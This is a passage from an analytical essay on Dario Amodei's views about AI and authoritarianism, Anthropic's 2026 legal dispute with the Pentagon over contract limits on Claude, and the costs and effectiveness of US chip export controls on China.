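Patel asked why this was a reason for hope, since democracy could just as easily be the system that stops working. Amodei admitted that "it could go either way".

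The history of feudalism gives Amodei's argument little support. Serfdom had largely disappeared from England by 1600, long before the first factories. In Russia it lasted until 1861, and the tsars ruled for another half-century after abolishing it. Industry later supplied Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union with the railways, radios and weapons they used to control their populations.

AI could also plausibly weaken democracy. Governments have often given ordinary people rights because they needed them as workers, soldiers and taxpayers. Britain extended the vote to nearly all adult men in 1918, after a war that had required millions of them to fight. In 1980 striking Polish shipyard workers forced a communist government to accept an independent trade union. If AI did most of the work and the fighting, a strike or a mutiny would threaten a government much less. Amodei expects AI to replace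 a great deal of human labor, which is a reason to doubt this political hope.

People can also decide that a system is immoral without being able to end it. Many had condemned slavery long before it was abolished, and ending it in the United States took a civil war. Citizens under constant AI surveillance might hate their government and still be unable to act. Outsiders would then have to decide whether to intervene, which leads back to the view Amodei said he wasn't endorsing.

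### AI on the citizen's side

Amodei also suggested giving everyone in an authoritarian country a personal AI to protect them from surveillance. Ideally, the government could not take it away without losing power. He hoped AI might even have a "dissolving effect" on authoritarian rule, though he recalled that people had once expected the same of the internet and social media. Patel thought the internet had helped authoritarian governments more than anyone expected. In response, Amodei proposed trying ten ideas, seeing which ones worked, and then trying others.

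A personal AI could disguise a person's writing style, translate banned news or detect spyware, but it couldn't hide a face from a street camera. If it ran in a foreign data center, the government could block the connection, as China already blocks many foreign websites.

A model that runs on the user's own computer would be harder for a government to block. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer political questions that the original avoids, and let anyone download the result. Someone in China could run a model like this offline if they had a powerful enough computer.

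But they would also have to want it. The economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang, one of Beraja's co-authors, gave students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet for 18 months. Nearly half never used it, and almost none of the others spent time on foreign news sites. When the researchers temporarily encouraged students to read such sites, many continued afterward and became more critical of the government. An AI that brings up news unprompted might do better than one that only answers questions, although the government's own AI could do the same with propaganda.

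The state may also control the device, which doesn't require advanced AI. In 2025 the BBC examined a phone smuggled out of North Korea. Every five minutes, the phone took a screenshot that the user couldn't open. It also replaced "South Korea" with "puppet state" as the user typed.

### Would a mediocre AI be enough?

Patel, who thinks the West was right to engage with China from the 1970s, gave North Korea as an example of what isolation can produce. He imagined the country having AI much worse than everyone else's but still good enough to keep its government in power.

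This is his strongest objection. A government's AI has to compete with the enemy's in a war, but at home it only has to outmatch citizens who may have no AI at all. The Kim family has ruled since 1948 without AI, so even a weak system would help it stay in power.

The hardware needed could be modest. If each of North Korea's 26 million people produced 15,000 words a day, the government would have to process about six million tokens a second. If one advanced chip running a small model could read 20,000 tokens a second, 300 chips would be enough. The government would still have to record all those words, and a small model would make many mistakes. But a dictator may not mind arresting some innocent people, and fear of the system could silence others.

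Keeping China behind at the frontier would therefore do more to prevent conquest than to prevent repression at home. Amodei's worst fears, such as personalized brainwashing and a fully automated army, probably require much better AI, so delaying it could still matter to people in authoritarian countries, though it wouldn't restore the freedom they have already lost.

### Democracies with the same tools

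Amodei's plan relies on democracies to use powerful AI more responsibly, though he doesn't take this for granted. He ranks democracies with strong AI second among those most likely to use AI to seize power, after the Chinese Communist Party and ahead of other undemocratic countries with large data centers. He ranks AI companies, including his own, fourth.

Amodei warns that AI tools need so few operators that a democratic government could get around the laws and customs that stop it from using its army or spies against its own people. He adds that some of these protections are already weakening in some democracies. He argues that democracies should use AI for defense in every way except those that would make them more like their enemies. He would rule out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home. He thinks autonomous weapons have legitimate uses, but wants more than a handful of people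 to control them, perhaps with oversight from outside the executive branch.

The United States has shown that a democracy can abuse surveillance and also correct the abuse. After the attacks of September 2001, the National Security Agency secretly collected records of Americans' phone calls on a huge scale. Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed the program in 2013, and Congress ended it two years later. A whistleblower in China would be unlikely to get the same result. But the American correction took more than a decade and depended on an insider. Automated surveillance would need fewer insiders, leaving fewer people who could expose it.

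### The dispute with the Department of Defense

Two weeks after the interview, Amodei was in open conflict with his own government over these limits. Anthropic supplied Claude to the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Anthropic's contracts prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives a timeline from the court's opinion. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to agree.

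On 26 February, Amodei refused to allow unrestricted use of Anthropic's models, saying he could not "in good conscience accede" to it, according to Fortune (2026). In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) stressed that he supported using AI to defeat autocratic adversaries, and that Anthropic had been the first frontier AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. President Trump ordered the whole government to stop using Anthropic's products. In March, Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, and the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

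The government had a serious argument that the head of Anthropic should not decide what the military may do, because voters can remove a president but not him. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in a statement quoted by Common Dreams, "We will not let ANY company dictate the terms". Anthropic replied that military decisions belong to the military, and that it had asked only for two broad exceptions.

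In January, Amodei had pointed out that the US Constitution would probably allow the government to record every conversation held in public. Until recently nobody could have sorted through the recordings, but the government could use AI to estimate the loyalty of most citizens from them. A contract that allows all lawful uses might permit this. Amodei would prefer to address the problem with a new law or even a constitutional amendment, which would be more democratic than a company's terms of sale, but without one those terms were one of the few limits.

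The Pentagon could have bought a different model, but it went much further and declared Anthropic a security risk. Anthropic says the label cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

American courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. Hegseth had used two laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the designation under one of them, finding that the administration had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its views. In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld it under the other by two votes to one. The majority said the government had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, and that the company's good intentions didn't matter. Anthropic said it had no remote "kill switch", but the judges answered that it shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version.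 They took seriously the danger that an overly restricted model might stop working during a military operation.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had written the law to deal with sabotage and deception, not to cover a supplier that openly enforced its terms. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The majority's concern is reasonable, since a model that stops working in battle could get soldiers killed. But Amodei's fear about AI starts with losing the people who can refuse an order. A model trained to refuse some orders might restore part of that protection, and the ruling lets the Pentagon treat such restrictions as a security risk. Letting a private company choose the restrictions would also be uncomfortable, especially as Amodei thinks AI companies need watching.

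Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon somewhat supports Amodei's belief that democracies are safer. The company publicly defied the defense secretary, sued the government and won one of its cases. It is hard to imagine DeepSeek defying the Chinese army in the same way. But the Pentagon's remaining label on Anthropic is still in force, and the appeals could last for years.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the decision gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks the court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

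## Do chip export controls work, and what do they cost?

Amodei wants to protect democracies' lead in AI mainly by keeping hardware out of China. He told Patel that democracies could sell cures to authoritarian countries, but not chips, data centers or "the AI industry itself". In his January essay, he also ruled out selling chipmaking machines. In the interview, he said the case for export controls was very clear and called the counterarguments "fishy". He thought the sales continued because of the money.

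### What the controls cover

The US Commerce Department runs the controls under a 2018 law. A company needs a license to send a listed product to China. Officials normally refuse licenses for the most advanced chips and decide case by case for some others. Anyone who deliberately breaks the rules can go to prison for up to 20 years. The rules also cover many foreign products made with American technology, which is why they apply to Nvidia's chips even though TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes them.

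Officials score a chip's power by multiplying the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each number it handles. Since October 2023, exporting a chip that scores 4,800 or more to China has required a license. A second test, based on performance per square millimeter, covers smaller chips that a buyer could combine.

| Chip | Trillions of 16-bit operations per second | Score | Score ÷ 4,800 |
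|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 (designed for China) | 148 | 2,400 | 0.5 |
| Nvidia A100 (Nvidia's best in 2020) | 312 | 5,000 | 1.04 |
| Huawei 910C (made in China) | 780 | 12,500 | 2.6 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 15,800 | 3.3 |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell generation) | 2,250 | 36,000 | 7.5 |

Chipmakers also need lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced kind, and the Dutch government has never let it sell one to China. SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, makes Huawei's AI chips on older machines, which takes more steps and produces more defective chips. Since December 2024, the United States has also restricted exports of the very fast memory that AI chips use.

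Data centers outside China are the weakest part of the export controls. The rules cover shipping a chip to China, but a Chinese company can rent the same chip in another country and use it over the internet.

### Four years of changing rules

- October 2022: The Biden administration restricted advanced chips and chipmaking machines. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its best chip that exchanged data with other chips slowly enough to be legal.
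- October 2023: The administration closed that gap, and Nvidia designed the much weaker H20.
- April 2025: The Trump administration blocked the H20. It reversed itself in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue. Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip.
- December 2025: After a summit with Xi Jinping, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the far more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. New licensing rules followed in January, along with a 25% tariff on the chips as they passed through the United States.
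- July 2026: Lawmakers added three measures on chips to the annual defense bill. Beijing called them a threat to global supply chains, according to Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.
- November 2026: Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China.

Washington approved ten Chinese buyers for the H200, but few chips arrived. On 14 July, Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, told Congress that exports so far had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 by late August. According to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026), the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but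 most had to stay outside mainland China.

Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of the H200's generation in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The company gave no reason for stopping the shipments, but AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) suggests a likely one. Two anonymous sources said that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large imports.

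These figures don't fit together well. At an assumed $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 chips, while 600,000 would cost $18 billion. Nvidia may not have recorded most of the sales yet, or the sources may have overestimated the stockpile. The 80,000 figure fits better with several companies having received 10,000 each.

Amodei's explanation, that the money was too good to refuse, has some support. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler pressed his staff to approve sales faster. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that the two companies were lobbying the administration in September to weaken the defense bill's chip measures. But by the autumn Beijing was limiting H200 sales more than Washington was, and by December the chipmakers seemed to be losing in Congress too.

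### The bills in the defense package

Support for tighter controls grew in November, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, stepped down over a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, an Nvidia partner based in Singapore. The US government suspects Megaspeed of helping China obtain restricted chips. Nvidia has since reinstated Huang, and on 3 December he told the Senate Banking Committee that computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China. He had not admitted this before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

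The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, agreed the same day to put three bills in the defense package. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes what they would do:

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. It also addresses the use of rented chips abroad.
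- The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent overseas.
- The MATCH Act would give allies 150 days to match American limits on chipmaking machines. Companies such as ASML would need American permission even to service restricted machines already in China.

Congress had not passed the package by 5 December. If it becomes law in January, the ban on Blackwell chips could end in mid-2028, but Amodei guesses that powerful AI could arrive as late as early 2029. H200 sales could also resume if both governments wanted them. The bills would therefore give him much of what he wants on machines, but only temporary restrictions on chips.

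### How chips limit AI

A company needs chips both to train a model and to run it. Suppose it trains one with 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the July FRONTIER Act, and its chips average 40% of their theoretical speed. Training would take about 290 days on 10,000 H200s, or 29 days on 100,000.

10,000 chips are enough to slowly train one large model. But researchers try many ideas that fail before they settle on a design, and a company that can test ten ideas at once will usually learn faster than one that has to test them one at a time.

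Compute also limits how many copies of a finished model can work at the same time, which matters more if AI becomes as capable as Amodei expects. The world has computing power equal to about 20 million H100s, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You, 2026). The H100 has the same processing speed as the H200 but less memory. The research group Epoch AI found that five American companies owned 71% of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share at about 11%, based on Epoch's data on the chips' power use.

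That gives the five American companies the equivalent of about 14.2 million H100s and China about 2.2 million. If one copy of a powerful model needed one H100, the American companies could run six to seven times as many copies. Stealing the model would not close this gap, because China would still need the chips to run it.

The ratio is rough. Chinese chips use more electricity for the same work, so 11% probably overstates China's share, but Epoch's ownership figures also miss some chips. As You points out, the leading AI companies use less than half of the world's AI compute. Much of America's compute runs other services, so the gap between OpenAI and DeepSeek may be larger or smaller than the gap between their countries.

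### What H200s would add to China's own supply

In June 2025, Kessler told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. Three months later, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. Each 910C has about 79% of an H200's processing speed, so 600,000 would match the total processing speed of roughly 473,000 H200s. The table compares possible H200 imports with that planned output.

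| H200s imported | Where the number comes from | Share of Huawei's planned 910C output for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | Five companies with 10,000 each | 11% |
| 200,000 | Upper end of the approvals Beijing was reportedly considering in July | 42% |
| 600,000 | The reported stockpile in Hong Kong | 127% |
| 1 million | Ten companies with 100,000 each | 211% |

Huawei makes other AI chips and has Chinese competitors, so the shares of total Chinese output would be lower. On the other hand, the H200 has faster memory, which helps a great deal in running large models. The stockpile could still add about a year of Huawei's best production, or about 27% of the compute China already has. The small shipments that did arrive matter much less.

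Large orders of weaker chips can also provide a lot of computing power. AsiaOne mentions orders by three big Chinese internet companies for over 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with the export rules. If every card scored just under 4,800, the orders would have the raw processing power of about 900,000 H200s. The cards are much worse than H200s at working together on a single model, so they would be more useful for running AI than for training it. Amodei wants to limit the number of AI workers China can run, and limiting the power of each chip is a poor way to do that if a company can buy millions of weaker ones.

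### Smuggling, renting and copying

Price is the best sign that chips are scarce in China. By the end of October, sellers there were offering a server with eight H200s for more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000), roughly three times the price a year earlier, according to one of AsiaOne's sources. If smuggling were easy, traders would have brought in more chips and the price would have fallen. American controls cause only part of the scarcity, because Beijing also limits imports.

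Smugglers still bring many AI chips into China. Servers with Blackwell chips, which no one may legally ship to China, were on sale for more than 20 million yuan. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. At $30,000 each, 140,000 chips would be worth $4.2 billion, which is more than the $1 billion worth Amodei thought a country might smuggle in but far less than the $100 billion worth he thought it couldn't hide.

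Nvidia now has software called Fleet Intelligence that can track its chips. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that specialized AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use the software. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang wrote to the Senate that he had come to recognize that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

Renting chips abroad is simpler, since nobody has to hide anything. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Scott cited reports of Chinese developers using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Chinese companies tried to rent more capacity abroad in November because they expected Congress to act. Renting is less dangerous than selling because the chips stay where a government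 friendly to the United States could shut them off. But a company that has finished training a model on rented chips can take the model home.

Chinese developers can also save compute through distillation, which means asking a stronger model a huge number of questions and training their own model on the answers. Ten days after the interview with Patel, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic is well placed to spot such accounts, but it competes with all three companies and can't see how much the exchanges improved their models. Chip controls don't directly prevent distillation. Distillation helps a developer catch up more than it helps it get ahead, because the answers come from a model that already exists.

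### How far behind are China's models?

Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index and compares when each country's models reached a given score. From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concluded that the gap had "closed almost completely". Part of its evidence was Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In March 2026 the best American model scored 1,503 and the best Chinese one 1,464, according to The Next Web (2026). Under Arena's scoring formula, a 39-point lead means voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time.

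The two findings are compatible because two models can give equally pleasant answers to ordinary questions even if only one can work alone for hours on a hard programming problem. Working alone on hard problems is much closer to what Amodei means by powerful AI, so Epoch's index is the better measure for assessing his argument.

Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, so this suggests that the gap between the US and China was no wider than before. All these comparisons leave out models that companies keep from the public, such as Mythos in April.

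### If the controls work, why is the gap so small?

Many people saw DeepSeek's R1 as proof that export controls on chips had failed. According to a Stanford analysis cited by TIME, more than half of the researchers behind R1 had never left China to study or work. Chip controls can't remove that talent, and a shortage of chips may have pushed the team to find more efficient methods.

Amodei argued in 2025 that better methods make chips more valuable, because the company with the most chips can use the same methods on a larger scale. DeepSeek's R1 was weak evidence against the controls, since the company had trained R1's base model largely on Nvidia H800 chips, which were legal when Nvidia sold them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the chip ban, not money.

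But the later evidence is harder for Amodei to dismiss, because the large American advantage in chips has so far produced a small advantage in models. If the compute needed for a given level of ability falls fourfold a year, as he guesses, a country with between a sixth and a seventh of its rival's compute should be about 16 months behind. China has usually been about seven months behind. Distillation, rented chips, smuggling or skill could explain the difference.

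The gap might widen later. Controls take years to have their full effect, because old chips keep working and buyers stockpile before each new rule. The H200 decision also weakened them in 2026. If AI increasingly does the research, each country's compute will determine how many AI systems it can use as researchers, and a sevenfold advantage could matter much more than it did when human talent was the main limit. A wider gap is a reasonable prediction, but the model comparisons so far don't confirm it.

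### Would China build its own chips faster?

ASML argues that the MATCH Act would speed up the development of Chinese chipmaking machines, according to *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 快科技. The argument is a good one, because a Chinese chipmaker that can buy from ASML has little reason to spend years helping a local supplier improve bad machines. If it can't buy abroad, it has to buy from that supplier, which then gains the money and experience it needs to improve.

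China was already trying to become self-sufficient in chips, though. It set up a large state investment fund for the industry in 2014, eight years before the main American controls. Even stronger evidence came when the United States offered to sell the H200, a better chip than any Chinese company could make. The Chinese government restricted imports and reportedly wanted companies to run their models on Chinese processors. Selling more H200s would probably not have persuaded it to give up on Huawei.

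Restricting exports of chipmaking machines slows China now but may lead to a stronger Chinese industry later. Suppose, with invented dates, that China would make its own advanced lithography machines by 2038 if it could keep buying from ASML, and by 2034 if it could not. Someone who expects the critical years for AI to be 2027 to 2030 should favor cutting off sales, while someone who expects them around 2036 should favor continuing sales, because a ban would have led China to make its own machines by then.

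Amodei's timeline therefore supports the controls. In a January footnote, he wrote that he would withhold chips even if powerful AI were much further off. That position is harder to defend, because he would have to show either that controls barely speed up China's own chip industry or that the delay is worth having whenever it comes.

### Nvidia's case for selling

Huang told the Senate that the United States "is best served when the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology". Programmers around the world write AI software for Nvidia's chips, and each program makes those chips more useful to the next buyer. If Chinese developers have to write for Huawei's chips instead, Huawei's software will improve, and it could then sell complete AI systems in Asia and Africa. Sales to China also pay for Nvidia's research, and the United States has more leverage in a dispute with a country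 that depends on American chips.

Amodei mocked this argument in his January essay, comparing it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing had made the missile casings. The comparison is unfair, since most AI chips do ordinary commercial work, but he is right that a large market share doesn't make the buyer harmless. Chips keep working after sales stop, so China could stockpile them during a period of dependence. Dependence on Nvidia's software is also weaker than it may seem, at least for the largest AI companies. Anthropic itself trains models on chips from Google and Amazon as well as Nvidia.

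The argument is stronger for other countries. A government in Africa choosing between Huawei and Nvidia will care about price, support and how many local programmers know the system. If sales at home help Huawei become a good supplier, the United States could lose influence in countries it isn't trying to keep chips from. But Huawei will have few chips to export as long as Chinese companies can't get enough, and American companies could use that time to win customers outside China.

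Huang also said that America should get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country. His disagreement with Amodei is partly about how large the American advantage needs to be. Selling older chips would probably leave the United States ahead, but by less than Amodei wants.

### The cost to diplomacy

In October 2025, soon after the United States extended its trade restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, China announced sweeping controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets, cars and weapons. The two governments suspended both measures for a year in November. China can therefore make export controls expensive for industries unrelated to AI. An American president may trade the controls away to end those losses, and the H200 decision did follow trade talks.

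Export controls haven't made cooperation on AI impossible. The US and Chinese governments held talks on AI in September 2026, two months after Congress moved to tighten the controls. It is harder to know what Beijing might have agreed to without them.

The MATCH Act could also damage relations with allies. The Dutch government says the act goes too far and would hurt European industry (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*). China accounts for about 20% of ASML's sales this year, so Dutch workers and investors would bear much of the cost of an American policy. If ASML complies and a competitor in another country doesn't, the Netherlands will lose the business without keeping the machines out of China.

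Amodei's coalition of democracies would need the Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan more than almost anyone else, because they make the chips and the machines that produce them. Forcing them to comply may work this time. But Amodei wants members to join because they benefit, and Washington could offer to compensate ASML for some of its losses if it wanted the controls to last.

### What Anthropic gains and loses

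Anthropic has a clear commercial interest in these controls. Cheap Chinese models compete with Claude around the world, and their developers could lower prices further if they had more chips. Anthropic also needs huge numbers of chips, and American companies can't buy the ones that go to China.

In his February 2026 statement about the Department of War, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. That would be about 3% to 5% of its 2025 revenue of $9–10 billion. The estimate of lost revenue is the company's own, and it leaves out any benefit to Anthropic from having weaker Chinese rivals. Amodei was also criticizing an important investor and supplier, since Nvidia, whose chip sales to China he wants to stop, agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic.

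Amodei argued for a lead over China before that lead was worth much money to Anthropic, which suggests that he believes in the idea. Neither his sincerity nor Nvidia's interest in selling chips shows whose arguments are right. He calls the other side's case fishy because of the money involved, but a critic can fairly say the same about his.

### Patel's moral objection

Chip export controls may be a mistake even if they work perfectly. Patel pointed out that the West chose to engage with an authoritarian China in the 1970s and 1980s, and he thinks this was right because more than a billion people became much better off. Isolation might not have made China democratic anyway. He argued that AI could bring similar gains to the US and China if each used its own data centers for different work and they traded the results.

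Engagement with China brought enormous gains. The World Bank estimates that close to 800 million people in China escaped extreme poverty over four decades. Chinese workers and domestic reforms deserve most of the credit, but those reforms relied on foreign customers, investment and machines. Americans got cheaper goods, though economists have estimated that competition from Chinese imports eliminated about two million US jobs between 1999 and 2011.

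The price of H200s gives a hint of what the two economies are losing. A Chinese buyer was paying more than $100,000 for a chip that Nvidia might sell for $30,000, and a legal sale could have created value equal to the difference for someone. That gap would shrink if more chips reached China, and Beijing itself is blocking many of these sales, but a complete American ban would make the loss permanent.

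Amodei answered that he was worried about the Chinese government, not the Chinese people, and that people everywhere should benefit. Selling cures would let Chinese people benefit without giving their government more computing power. He also told Patel that growth "will come very easily" once powerful AI exists, almost faster than people can absorb it. He thinks political freedom and a fair distribution of wealth will be hard to achieve, so policy should focus on them.

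A cure for cancer is a good example for Amodei because it would help Chinese patients as much as American ones and would be almost useless for running a surveillance system or an army. If China got all of AI's medical discoveries at a fair price, its people would lose less from the chip ban than Patel fears.

But chips have benefits beyond medicine. They can also run a tutor for a village school or an assistant for an overworked doctor, and foreign companies can't ship those services to China the way they ship drugs. Chinese users could reach them over the internet, but Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, and Beijing blocks most foreign chatbots. They will have to rely mainly on Chinese models running on whatever chips China has. The ban would make those services scarcer or more expensive for hundreds of millions of people who have no say in what their government does.

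Amodei's point about growth is also an argument against export controls. If powerful AI makes growth easy, a country that can't get enough chips to run it may not grow as easily, and China's people would then miss the growth that he says policy no longer needs to worry about. He could reply that China will have plenty of AI before long, but then the controls won't keep its government weak for long either.

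Withholding chips also wouldn't give anyone in China more freedom or a larger share of the wealth, the two things Amodei thinks policy should aim for. It might prevent some forms of repression that need very advanced AI, and it might protect people in other countries from a stronger Chinese army. Those could be good enough reasons, but Chinese citizens would lose some prosperity mostly for the safety of others, and Amodei didn't say how much of that loss he would accept.

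He also gave no condition for ending the ban. The West could deepen its engagement with China as relations improved. Amodei accepts that AI will spread eventually, but he hasn't said whether he would allow chip sales after a verified safety agreement, after political reform, or only once China could make equally good chips itself.
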